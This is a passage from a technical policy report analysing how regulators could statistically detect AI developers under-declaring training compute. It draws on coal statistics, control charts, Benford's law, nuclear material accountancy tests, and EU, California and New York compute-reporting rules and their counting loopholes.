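Official statistics can also change long after the years they describe. In 2015 China's statistics bureau raised its coal consumption figures for years going back to 2000, after a national economic census found consumption that earlier statistics had missed, much of it by small companies. The largest increases were about 17 per cent, and the figure for 2012 rose by about 600 million tonnes.

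If a country had burned 17 per cent more coal than it reported, a perfectly accurate outside estimate would have given a residual of −ln(1.17) = −0.16 before the country revised its figures and zero afterwards. In a monitor with a baseline estimated from the old figures, −0.16 would count as normal, and the corrected figures would appear as a sudden increase in reporting. If the analyst recalculated the whole series from the new edition, the old shortfall would disappear from the record. A regulator that allows developers to correct earlier declarations would need to keep each version and the reason for the change.

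The correction was large for one country but small compared with the noise in the global carbon budget. Burning 600 million tonnes of coal releases roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.27 GtC. That is about a third of the standard deviation of the annual budget imbalance, so monitoring the world total would usually have missed a shortfall of this size even after 30 years.

In measurements published the same year, Chinese coal released about 40 per cent less carbon per tonne than the international default value implied. Independent estimates of China's emissions that relied on the default had therefore been too high. An analyst who compared China's reports with such an estimate in 2014 would have faced errors in both the reported coal consumption and the estimate.

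### Control charts that use only reported emissions

Statisticians have also applied control charts to greenhouse gas emissions from countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. They used a CUSUM and three versions of the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). An EWMA gives the most weight to recent observations:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

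Here x_t is the newest observation, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest observation has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent and the one before that 12.8 per cent. The second version smooths the result again, and the third smooths it a third time. All these charts monitor the variance of emissions instead of their average level.

The charts use repetitive sampling, with an inner and an outer pair of limits on each chart. A value outside the outer limits triggers an alarm, and a value inside the inner limits counts as normal. If a value falls between the inner and outer limits, the analyst takes another sample. A factory can do that by testing more products, but a country has only one total for each year's emissions.

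The statisticians recommend the charts to countries for assessing their own emissions, which is reasonable because a country that trusts its own data may want to know when its emissions have changed. Detecting under-reporting is a different task. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) describes the standard procedure for control charts, in which the user calibrates the chart on data from a period without faults and then applies it to new data. If a country has always under-reported, the calibration data contain the same fault as the new data.

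Simple algebra shows why the chart then fails. Suppose a country always reports a fraction 1 − m of its true emissions x_t. The average of its reports and their standard deviation both shrink by the same factor, so the standardised reports are

[(1 − m)x_t − (1 − m)x̄] / [(1 − m)s] = (x_t − x̄)/s

where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of true emissions in the calibration period. The fraction m has disappeared. A CUSUM or EWMA of these values is exactly the same whether the country reports everything or leaves out half. A chart of the variance has the same weakness, since the variance and its limits both shrink by (1 − m)².

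If the country starts omitting 20 per cent of its emissions after the calibration period, its reported emissions fall and a chart of the average may raise an alarm. But closing power stations would produce the same fall. The problem is worse for compute declarations, because each model may legitimately use several times more or less compute than the last. A regulator can infer little about honesty from a change in the declared figure unless it also has an estimate of what the figure should have been.

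### Digit tests

Forensic accountants sometimes look for invented figures by examining their first digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that the first digit is d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Someone who invents numbers may use the digits too evenly. If all nine first digits were equally likely, each figure would add 0.19 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of invention, so after about 16 figures the data would typically be 20 times as probable under invention as under Benford's law.

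A developer that multiplies its true figures by a constant leaves no such trace, because Benford's law is unaffected by a change of scale. Take ten models whose training compute doubles each time, in any unit:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512

If the developer leaves out 20 per cent of each, it declares:

0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6, 51.2, 102.4, 204.8, 409.6

In both lists, three figures begin with 1, two begin with 2, and one begins with each of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so a test of first digits gives the same result for both.

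Reported figures alone might still reveal one suspicious pattern, with many declarations just below 10²⁵ FLOP and very few just above it. Some developers might be under-reporting, but others might have legally stopped training early to stay under the threshold. A regulator would need evidence of the compute they actually used to tell them apart.

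## Simulation and plant evidence: accounts of nuclear material

Sequential tests of declared quantities have their longest history in nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The hardest plants to check are reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract its plutonium. The plutonium moves through pipes and tanks in solution, so nobody can count it piece by piece. Instead the operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is inside, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for amounts that do not add up. They call the gap material unaccounted for (MUF):

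MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be in the plant. The last term is the amount the operator measures there. With perfect measurements, MUF would equal the amount missing. Real measurements have errors, so MUF varies around zero even when no material is missing. A positive MUF suggests a loss. The sign is reversed for compute declarations, where a negative residual suggests under-reporting.

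Conventional accounting closes this balance about once a year. Near-real-time accountancy closes it every few days or hours while the plant keeps running, giving inspectors a series of MUF values to test in sequence. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared the SPRT with two versions of Page's test on simulated balances of this kind.

A later study from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany, *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985), gives much more detail. It models a plant that processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and holds about 450 kg at any time. The operator closes the material balance every five working days, and the standard deviation of one MUF value is 4 kg.

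### One measurement, two balances

The inventory that closes one period also opens the next, so any error in measuring it enters both balances with opposite signs. Suppose that 251 kg of plutonium enters and leaves the model plant in each period, and that the true inventory stays at 450 kg. If the operator measures the middle inventory as 447 kg and everything else correctly, the two balances are

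first period: 450 + 251 − 251 − 447 = +3

second period: 447 + 251 − 251 − 450 = −3

No material is missing, and the two errors cancel in the total. If all errors in the model plant were random, neighbouring balances would have a correlation of about −0.48.

Systematic errors, by contrast, make the balances positively correlated. The model assumes that the input measurements have an unknown constant error, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, that shifts every balance by the same amount. With this and smaller systematic errors included, the correlation is +0.13 between neighbouring balances and +0.41 between those that are not neighbours.

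Over 60 balances, about 15 tonnes of plutonium passes through the plant. The random errors mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 6 kg. The systematic errors accumulate and raise the standard deviation to 154 kg. If the operator recalibrated the instruments after every period, it would be 21 kg.

An overestimate of one model's training compute does not cause an underestimate of the next, so errors in compute declarations do not cancel as they can in nuclear material accounts. Shared errors also make the residuals positively correlated, which increases the variance of their average.

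### Removing the correlation

Many sequential tests need independent observations, so analysts transform the balances first. K. B. Stewart proposed a way to do this in 1958. At the start of the second period, the inspector has two figures for the inventory, the book value and the measured value. His method combines them, giving more weight to the more precise one.

With only random errors in the model plant, the book value gets a weight of 0.476 and the measured value 0.524. In the example, the opening inventory becomes 0.476 × 450 + 0.524 × 447 = 448.4 kg, and the second balance is −1.6 kg instead of −3. In general,

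transformed MUF₂ = MUF₂ + 0.476 × MUF₁

This value is uncorrelated with MUF₁, and its standard deviation is 2.7 kg instead of 3.1 kg. The weight on the book value rises to about 0.73 in later periods. Each transformed balance then includes much of the material missing from earlier periods, so a steady loss accumulates. A loss of 1.25 kg per period eventually shifts the transformed balances by about 4.6 kg, compared with their standard deviation of 2.5 kg.

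When systematic errors persist, the transformation subtracts from each balance the best prediction from the earlier balances, which includes an estimate of the systematic error. After many periods without a loss, this estimate is good and a new loss is easy to detect. But if the loss began in the first period, the estimate includes the loss, and the subtraction removes it.

### Which losses the tests detect

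Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests over 60 periods. Each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole series. The cumulative test adds up the original balances and compares the running total with a boundary after every period. Page's test, the CUSUM that resets at zero, can use either the original balances or the transformed ones.

The power-one test adds up transformed balances, each divided by its standard deviation. Its boundary after i balances is √[(i + q)(ln(1 + i/q) − 2 ln α)], where q is a constant the inspector chooses. With α = 0.05 and q = 1, the boundary after 60 balances is 24.8, or 3.2 standard deviations of the total. Like the anytime-valid tests described earlier, this test keeps its false-alarm probability below α even if it runs forever. If the balances are independent, it also eventually detects any constant loss with probability one, hence the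 name.

The next table gives the probability of an alarm by the end of the 60 periods. The second column shows the best result any test could achieve if the inspector knew exactly when the losses occurred.

| Loss | Best possible | Cumulative | Page's, original balances | Page's, transformed balances | Power-one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 kg over periods 1–40 | 99.9% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 99.8% | 79.2% |
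| 50 kg over periods 21–60 | 99.9% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 50 kg over periods 10–15 and 35–40 | 99.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 50 kg over all 60 periods | 9.3% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 500 kg over all 60 periods | 94.5% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 26.4% | 49.6% |

Fifty kilograms is about a third of 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant in this time. Page's test on transformed balances almost always detects that loss if some periods are free of it, because those periods reveal the systematic error. If the loss covers all 60 periods, the test performs little better than chance, and it raises an alarm only about a quarter of the time even when the loss is ten times as large.

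Detection times also depend on a clean period. When the loss began in period 21, Page's test raised an alarm in period 31.5 on average, after about 13 of the 50 kg had gone. The power-one test took three periods longer. When the loss ran from period 1 to period 40, Page's test raised its alarm in period 49.5 on average, because it generally missed the loss while it was happening and reacted to the change when the loss stopped. A regulator using such a test on a developer that had under-declared since its first report could likewise get its first alarm after the developer started declaring accurately.

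No test was best for every pattern. Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running one test on the cumulative total and one on the transformed balances, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. They advise against running all the tests at once because the false-alarm rate would no longer be controlled. Page's test on transformed balances is still in use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4* teaches users of its safeguards software to calculate detection probabilities with this test.

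### The best guarantee against a careful diverter

An inspector does not know how a diverter will spread a loss over time. In 1981, Rudolf Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech worked out what detection probability the inspector can still guarantee. In their problem, the diverter wants to remove a total amount L over a fixed number of periods and chooses how much to take in each, while the inspector may use any test with a given false-alarm probability. A test's guaranteed detection probability is its probability of detecting the loss pattern it is worst at detecting.

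Consider first a single test of the sum of all the balances. The expected sum is L however the diverter divides the loss, so the pattern makes no difference. If the standard deviation of the sum is s and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the detection probability is always

Φ(L/s − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

No other test with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher probability of detection, because the plain sum of the balances is the most powerful test for one pattern of losses. If the inspector knew the pattern, the most powerful test would be a weighted sum of the balances, with weights that depend on the pattern. For this particular pattern, all the weights are equal. The loss in each period is proportional to the covariance between that period's balance and the total. In the model plant, the loss is spread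 almost evenly, with about 1 per cent more in the first and last periods than in the others.

With s = 154 kg, the total loss must be about 450 kg for the inspector to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. This is 3 per cent of the plutonium that enters the plant, and it equals 2.93 × s, the same multiple that set the smallest detectable shift in compute residuals. Closing the balance more often does not lower this amount.

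Frequent testing gives earlier warning but slightly lowers the chance of detection. The cumulative test in the table can raise an alarm after any period, and it detects the evenly spread 500 kg loss 90.3 per cent of the time instead of 94.5. Across all amounts, testing early lowered the guaranteed probability of detection by less than 10 percentage points in the Karlsruhe calculations. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* compares these tests and concludes that an inspector cannot have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at the same time.

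This is consistent with the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem. The SPRT needs the fewest reports on average to detect a shortfall of known, constant size, but it may continue past any deadline. Avenhaus and Jaech fix the deadline and let the opponent choose the pattern of the shortfall.

Their result also requires normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and known covariances. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call the covariance matrix the key quantity that determines the probability of detecting a loss. A plant can calculate this matrix from instrument tests, but a compute regulator would have to estimate it from a few reports or assume it.

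The diverter must also care only about the total and be free to spread it over every period. Someone who needs plutonium for a weapon roughly fits this description. A developer trying to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP does not, because it has to lower the figures for the particular models that would exceed the threshold. It also could not spread the omission over the whole series if audits had confirmed its first few declarations. The worst case for the regulator may therefore be less likely for compute than for plutonium, and a test for changes may do better than its guaranteed performance.

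### Gains over a yearly balance and the problem of 8 kilograms

A second Karlsruhe study, *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985), simulated plants of different sizes. It found that near-real-time accountancy, with its frequent balances, could reduce both the detectable amount and the detection time by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with yearly balances. These gains depended on operating conditions and held for several diversion patterns that the researchers considered realistic. By Avenhaus and Jaech's argument, the reduction in the detectable amount cannot extend to a loss spread in the least detectable way unless the measurements also improve.

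The IAEA wants to detect much smaller losses than those in the Karlsruhe table. Its benchmark for plutonium is 8 kg, which is two standard deviations of a five-day balance in the model plant. If somebody removed that amount within one period and the inspector tested only that balance, the chance of detection would be about 64 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the inspector tested all 60 balances at the same overall false-alarm rate, the chance that the affected balance would trigger an alarm would fall to about 16 per cent. Transforming the balances would raise it to about 45 per cent once earlier periods had revealed the systematic error. But if somebody spread the removal of 8 kg over all 60 periods, the chance of detection would be less than 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate.

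Real plants face the same difficulty. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* (Frey, Bakel and colleagues, 2011) reports that even the most optimistic near-real-time methods then in use had a low probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg at a plant as large as Rokkasho in Japan. Detection was weakest at the start of the process, where inspectors compare later measurements with the plutonium content declared by the fuel's shipper. That figure is calculated from the reactor's operation and is uncertain by 5 to 10 per cent.

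Cipiti, in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, used simulations with a modified Page's test to show the benefit of better measurements at this stage. In each run, a thief removed 8 kg of plutonium at a constant rate. When the spent-fuel measurement had random and systematic errors of 10 per cent each, the test detected only thefts that took about 4 hours or less. The limit rose to 8 hours with errors of 5 per cent, 320 hours with 1 per cent and 640 hours with 0.5 per cent.

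Detection improved so sharply when the inventory error fell from 5 to 1 per cent because this part of a large plant may hold 150 kg of plutonium. At 5 per cent, the inventory error alone is 7.5 kg, which is as large as the theft.

Flow meters and tank gauges can be accurate to about 0.1 per cent. In another simulation, Cipiti used them to detect a 1,600-hour removal before half the plutonium had been taken. But these instruments measure the solution, not the plutonium in it, so they could miss a theft if the thief replaced the stolen solution with a harmless chemical. Similarly, a precise record of how long a developer's chips ran would not show how much of that time went into training a particular model.

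### Alarms and shortfalls at real plants

Faulty data have caused alarms in tests on real measurements. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) analysed a week of trials with uranium at the Barnwell plant in the United States in May 1981. The data covered four tall columns in which the uranium inventory was hard to measure, and the analysis assumed random and systematic errors of 20 per cent each. Beedgen applied four tests to 19 material balances, each covering five hours. Page's test and two others raised no alarm, but the power-one test raised one in period 8.

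Beedgen then averaged the inventory readings over five hours and corrected measurement errors in one of the columns, and the alarm disappeared. This kind of checking helps a plant operator find faulty instruments, but it is risky for an inspector, because anyone who looks for errors only after an alarm will mostly find corrections that remove it. A compute regulator should therefore apply the same checks to declarations that raise no suspicion.

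At the Tokai plant in Japan, a large discrepancy built up over many years. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported the government's announcement in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illegally. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes extracted and averaged roughly 8 kg a year. CNIC's *Data*, a page by a Japanese campaign group, makes the general point that yearly material unaccounted for (MUF) below the IAEA's benchmark can add up to more than the benchmark over several years.

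Two months later the government revised the figure, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) describes.

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---:|
| Mixed with high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Lost through radioactive decay in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |
| Total shortfall first announced | 206 |

The science ministry blamed a computational error for the higher figure and noted that the amount of plutonium formed in reactor fuel is hard to estimate. According to the ministry, the IAEA endorsed the findings. The remaining gap of 59 kg is more than seven times the IAEA's benchmark, but the balance alone cannot show whether anyone took plutonium.

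Independent measurements had already pointed to the largest part of the discrepancy. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste. In 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved how it prepared and analysed samples, and the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

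### When the operator's figures may be false

The Karlsruhe comparison assumes that the operator reports its measurements truthfully. Avenhaus and colleagues stress this assumption because in practice inspectors have to verify the operator's data in some way. If an operator removes 8 kg and overstates the closing inventory by 8 kg, the balance comes out as if nothing were missing, so no statistical test of MUF can detect the removal.

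With compute declarations, the question is whether the reported figure is honest. The residual corresponds to the safeguards measure that takes the difference between the operator's figure and the inspector's own figure for the same material. MUF has a closer parallel in compute accounting, which checks whether declared uses add up to the total that a developer's chips delivered.

*Material Accountability and Its Verification*, by Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, analyses a system that uses both measures. The inspector first compares some of the operator's data with independent measurements. If the differences are small enough to be measurement error, the inspector accepts all of the operator's data and uses them to calculate the balance. Someone diverting material can falsify the data, which the comparison may detect, or leave the data alone, in which case the balance may reveal the loss. The two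 checks are statistically dependent, but in a realistic example, ignoring the dependence reduced accuracy only slightly.

At Tokai, the first kind of check revealed the errors in the waste figures. The inspectors could sample the same tanks as the operator and measure the plutonium directly. A compute regulator usually cannot remeasure a finished training run, so it depends on the remaining records and what it can infer from them.

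## What developers must declare, and how often

The operator of a reprocessing plant can close its material balance every few days, but an AI developer has far fewer occasions to declare training compute. The European Union requires a figure for the largest models, usually once per model. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but do not require developers to declare it.

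### What each law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or when it becomes clear that it will. The Commission's guidelines call for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the developer estimated it. Rounding changes the figure by at most about 5 per cent.

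Developers of smaller general-purpose models, generally those above 10²³ FLOP, do not have to notify anyone. They must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they provide it only on request. Developers of open-source models below the higher threshold may be exempt. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that developers submit, including threshold notifications and incident reports, but does not list any regular report of compute figures.

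Only the Commission can enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

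The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before releasing one, a developer must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but has no separate ban on false compute figures.

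The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same threshold, requires similar reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement must name the developer's owners and contacts, and include any other information that a new office in the Department of Financial Services requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the office can also make rules. New York could therefore probably add compute figures without passing another law.

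| Law | Threshold | Compute figure | Main filings | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | One notification per model; documentation on request | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | Report for each new model; risk summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No, but the state may add one | As in California, plus a statement every two years | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |

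Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also gives outside auditors a role. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Those deadlines do not include a schedule for compute declarations, but auditors with access to a company's records could check its declared compute if their instructions covered it.

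President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Under that order, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including runs they planned to start within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

### The notified figure may be a forecast

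The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate a model's compute before they start the large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week period begins then. Otherwise the developer must track its compute and notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold.

The notification contains the estimate that triggered the duty to notify, and the final total may differ. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, extends it, and notifies the Commission when it expects to reach 1.0 × 10²⁵. It then extends the run again and finishes at 1.6 × 10²⁵. Every statement was honest when the developer made it, but a perfect estimate of the final compute would give a residual of −0.47.

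Under the guidelines' notification rules, a developer does not have to report a second figure when training ends. But it must keep its technical documentation up to date, so the Commission can request the final figure. For a sequential test, the Commission would need to request it for every model, not just suspicious-looking ones.

Such requests would also help with models that never appear in a notification. A developer that under-reports the compute of a model just above the threshold may send no notification, so if the regulator tested only notified figures, the series would omit the model for which under-reporting mattered most.

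### The choice of calculation method

Developers may calculate training compute from chip use, from parameters and training tokens, or by any other method, as long as they count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. In one of the European Commission's examples of the chip-based method, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) of 50 per cent, the calculation is

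370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, the result would be 5.3 × 10²³, 20 per cent lower. A developer that always assumes the lower rate when its chips achieve the higher one would reproduce the base example exactly.

Letting developers choose how to calculate compute can lower the figures they declare. Suppose a developer calculates each model's compute twice, once from chip use and once from parameter and token counts, and always reports the lower figure. If both methods are unbiased and each has an independent random error of about 15 per cent, the average declaration will be about 8 per cent too low.

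### What the 30 per cent margin permits

An estimate must be accurate, in the developer's "best judgement", to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A declaration of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true total lies between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, a declaration can be up to 23 per cent below the true total (1/1.3 of it) or up to 43 per cent above it (1/0.7 of it).

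A developer that leaves out 25 per cent of its compute falls just outside the margin, since the missing amount is 33 per cent of the figure it reports, but one that leaves out 20 per cent stays inside. The next table shows five models from such a developer, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | True compute | Declared | Highest true total the margin allows |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
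| 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.16 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.76 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.40 |

Every declaration is within the margin, but together they leave out 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times the threshold.

The annex that sets the margin applies it to each estimate separately and does not mention errors that are always in the same direction. Read literally, it might protect a developer that knows its figure is 20 per cent too low, because that developer can truthfully judge the figure accurate to within 30 per cent. But the margin's stated purpose is to allow for the difficulty of obtaining precise figures. This supports a stricter reading, in which the margin does not excuse a developer that has a better figure and reports a lower one. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a known bias should appear in their records.

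The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act may offer a firmer basis for action, because it allows fines when a developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A series of low residuals could prompt such a request.

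If the law tolerates any shortfall inside the margin, a test for breaches is much weaker than a test for bias. The limit corresponds to a residual of ln(1/1.3) = −0.26. With σ = 0.3, an honest developer's residual would fall below it in about one report in five. To show that a developer's average declaration is outside the margin, the regulator must compare the developer's residuals with −0.26 instead of zero. With the same number of reports it needs to detect a 20 per cent omission in the base example, the regulator could then detect only an omission of about 38 per cent.

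These rules appear to have changed little since 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the July 2025 version. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) concerns training compute. The threshold may still change, since the Commission has said it is reviewing the 10²⁵ FLOP figure. A higher threshold would mean fewer notifications.

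### How counting rules create gaps without false statements

The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. However, the guidelines let developers exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, whose outputs help train the new model, or a reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers may also exclude experiments that contributed to the model only through what their staff learned.

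*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader rule that would count nearly all compute a developer spends on the way to the final system. It would exempt existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The next table applies both rules to an invented project, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Compute used | Counted by the Commission | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
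|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training a teacher model | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Abandoned trial runs | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Safety tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18.5 | 11.0 | 18.0 |

A developer that follows the Commission's rule declares 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator's estimate follows the broader rule, the residual is −0.49, even though the declaration is correct.

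The teacher model causes most of the difference. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that helped to train it. Casper and colleagues noted with approval that a draft of the Commission's guidelines counted teacher models. The final guidelines do not count them, but they do count the compute that a teacher uses to generate private training data.

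Synthetic data creates another gap, because developers must count the compute for private data but not for data that anyone can access. The developer in the example could drop below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, which would reduce its declaration to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for instance in the previous six months.

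Discarded work is harder to classify. The compute used to generate rejected samples counts if the developer trains on others from the same batch, but the compute used in a failed data-generation experiment does not count if the developer discards all the results. A developer may therefore declare less compute by calling a poor batch a failed experiment rather than the rejected part of a successful project.

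Later training can make an accurate declaration out of date. The preamble to the AI Act refers to work "prior to deployment", but the guidelines tell developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life. Suppose a developer declares 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at release and then adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. If the regulator estimates the current version's compute, the residual is −0.34. California and New York avoid part of this ambiguity by expressly counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

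The definition of training compute also changes at the systemic-risk threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define it as only the compute that contributes directly to updating parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A regulator that adds smaller models to lengthen a series would therefore mix two counting rules and have to adjust its estimates for each.

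### Itemised accounts

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers submit an itemised report that others can audit. For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, the report would contain:

- a description of the activity and its purpose
- any open resources it relied on
- the reasons for treating it as risk reduction, if the developer wants an exemption
- the estimates used, with a justification
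- the calculation and the final cost and compute

With an itemised report, the regulator could recalculate each declaration under one rule and compare it with an estimate that covers the same activities. In the invented project, the residual of −0.49 would disappear. The report would also show when a developer had changed its method, so the regulator would not mistake the change for a new shortfall.

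An itemised report cannot reveal an activity the developer leaves out, and the extra lines add no independent evidence if they all rely on the same utilisation figure. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that one can expose errors or fraud in the other. They acknowledge that detailed accounts would burden companies and could expose sensitive information.

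### How many informative reports a year

The number of products a developer releases is a poor guide to the number of EU notifications it must submit. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions it improves after release. A company that sells five systems based on one run might have to submit only one notification.

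No public register shows how many notifications each developer files, but the growth of training compute allows a rough estimate. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which means it tripled about every nine months. A developer that pre-trains a new generation of models each time its compute triples, with two sizes above the threshold in each generation, would file about 2.7 notifications a year. A developer that waits for a tenfold increase and trains one size above the threshold would file about two every three years.

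If the residuals of two models from the same generation have a correlation of 0.5, their two reports provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones, so 2.7 notifications a year are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reports. Correlation between generations reduces the number further. One to two independent reports a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large developer, and many smaller developers would file none.

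Models kept for internal use could add to this number. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. The guidelines include models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. Requests for documentation on smaller models would add more figures, though many of those models may share data and methods with larger ones.

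Requiring a separate report for every version would add almost no evidence. Suppose pre-training takes 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer makes five versions with 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training each. The regulator's estimate of pre-training has a standard error of 30 per cent, and all five totals share that error. Its estimates of the further training also have standard errors of 30 per cent, but these errors are independent. The errors in any two estimated totals then have a correlation of 0.97, and the five reports together provide as much evidence as 1.02 independent reports.

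### Why a threshold notice carries little information

A developer that publishes a transparency report under California or New York law indicates that its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but not how many more.

Leaving out 20 per cent of a model's compute moves its declared total below the threshold only if the true total is between 1 and 1.25 times the threshold. If developers' models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it, about one in 20 falls in that interval. For those models, an independent estimate with σ = 0.3 is too imprecise to show reliably whether the true total is above the threshold.

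Under the base example's assumptions, a compute figure provides about eight times as much evidence on average as a yes-or-no answer. This comparison favours the notices, because it assumes that the regulator knows about every model for which a developer published no notice. For models far above the threshold, the notices provide no evidence. A developer whose models each take 5 × 10²⁶ operations would give the same answer every time, even if it left out half its compute.

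## Measurement evidence: how well training compute can be estimated independently

The base example assumes that honest residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the independent estimate is right on average. Real estimates can be much more or much less accurate, depending on what the regulator knows about the model and the chips used to train it.

### Counting operations from parameters and data

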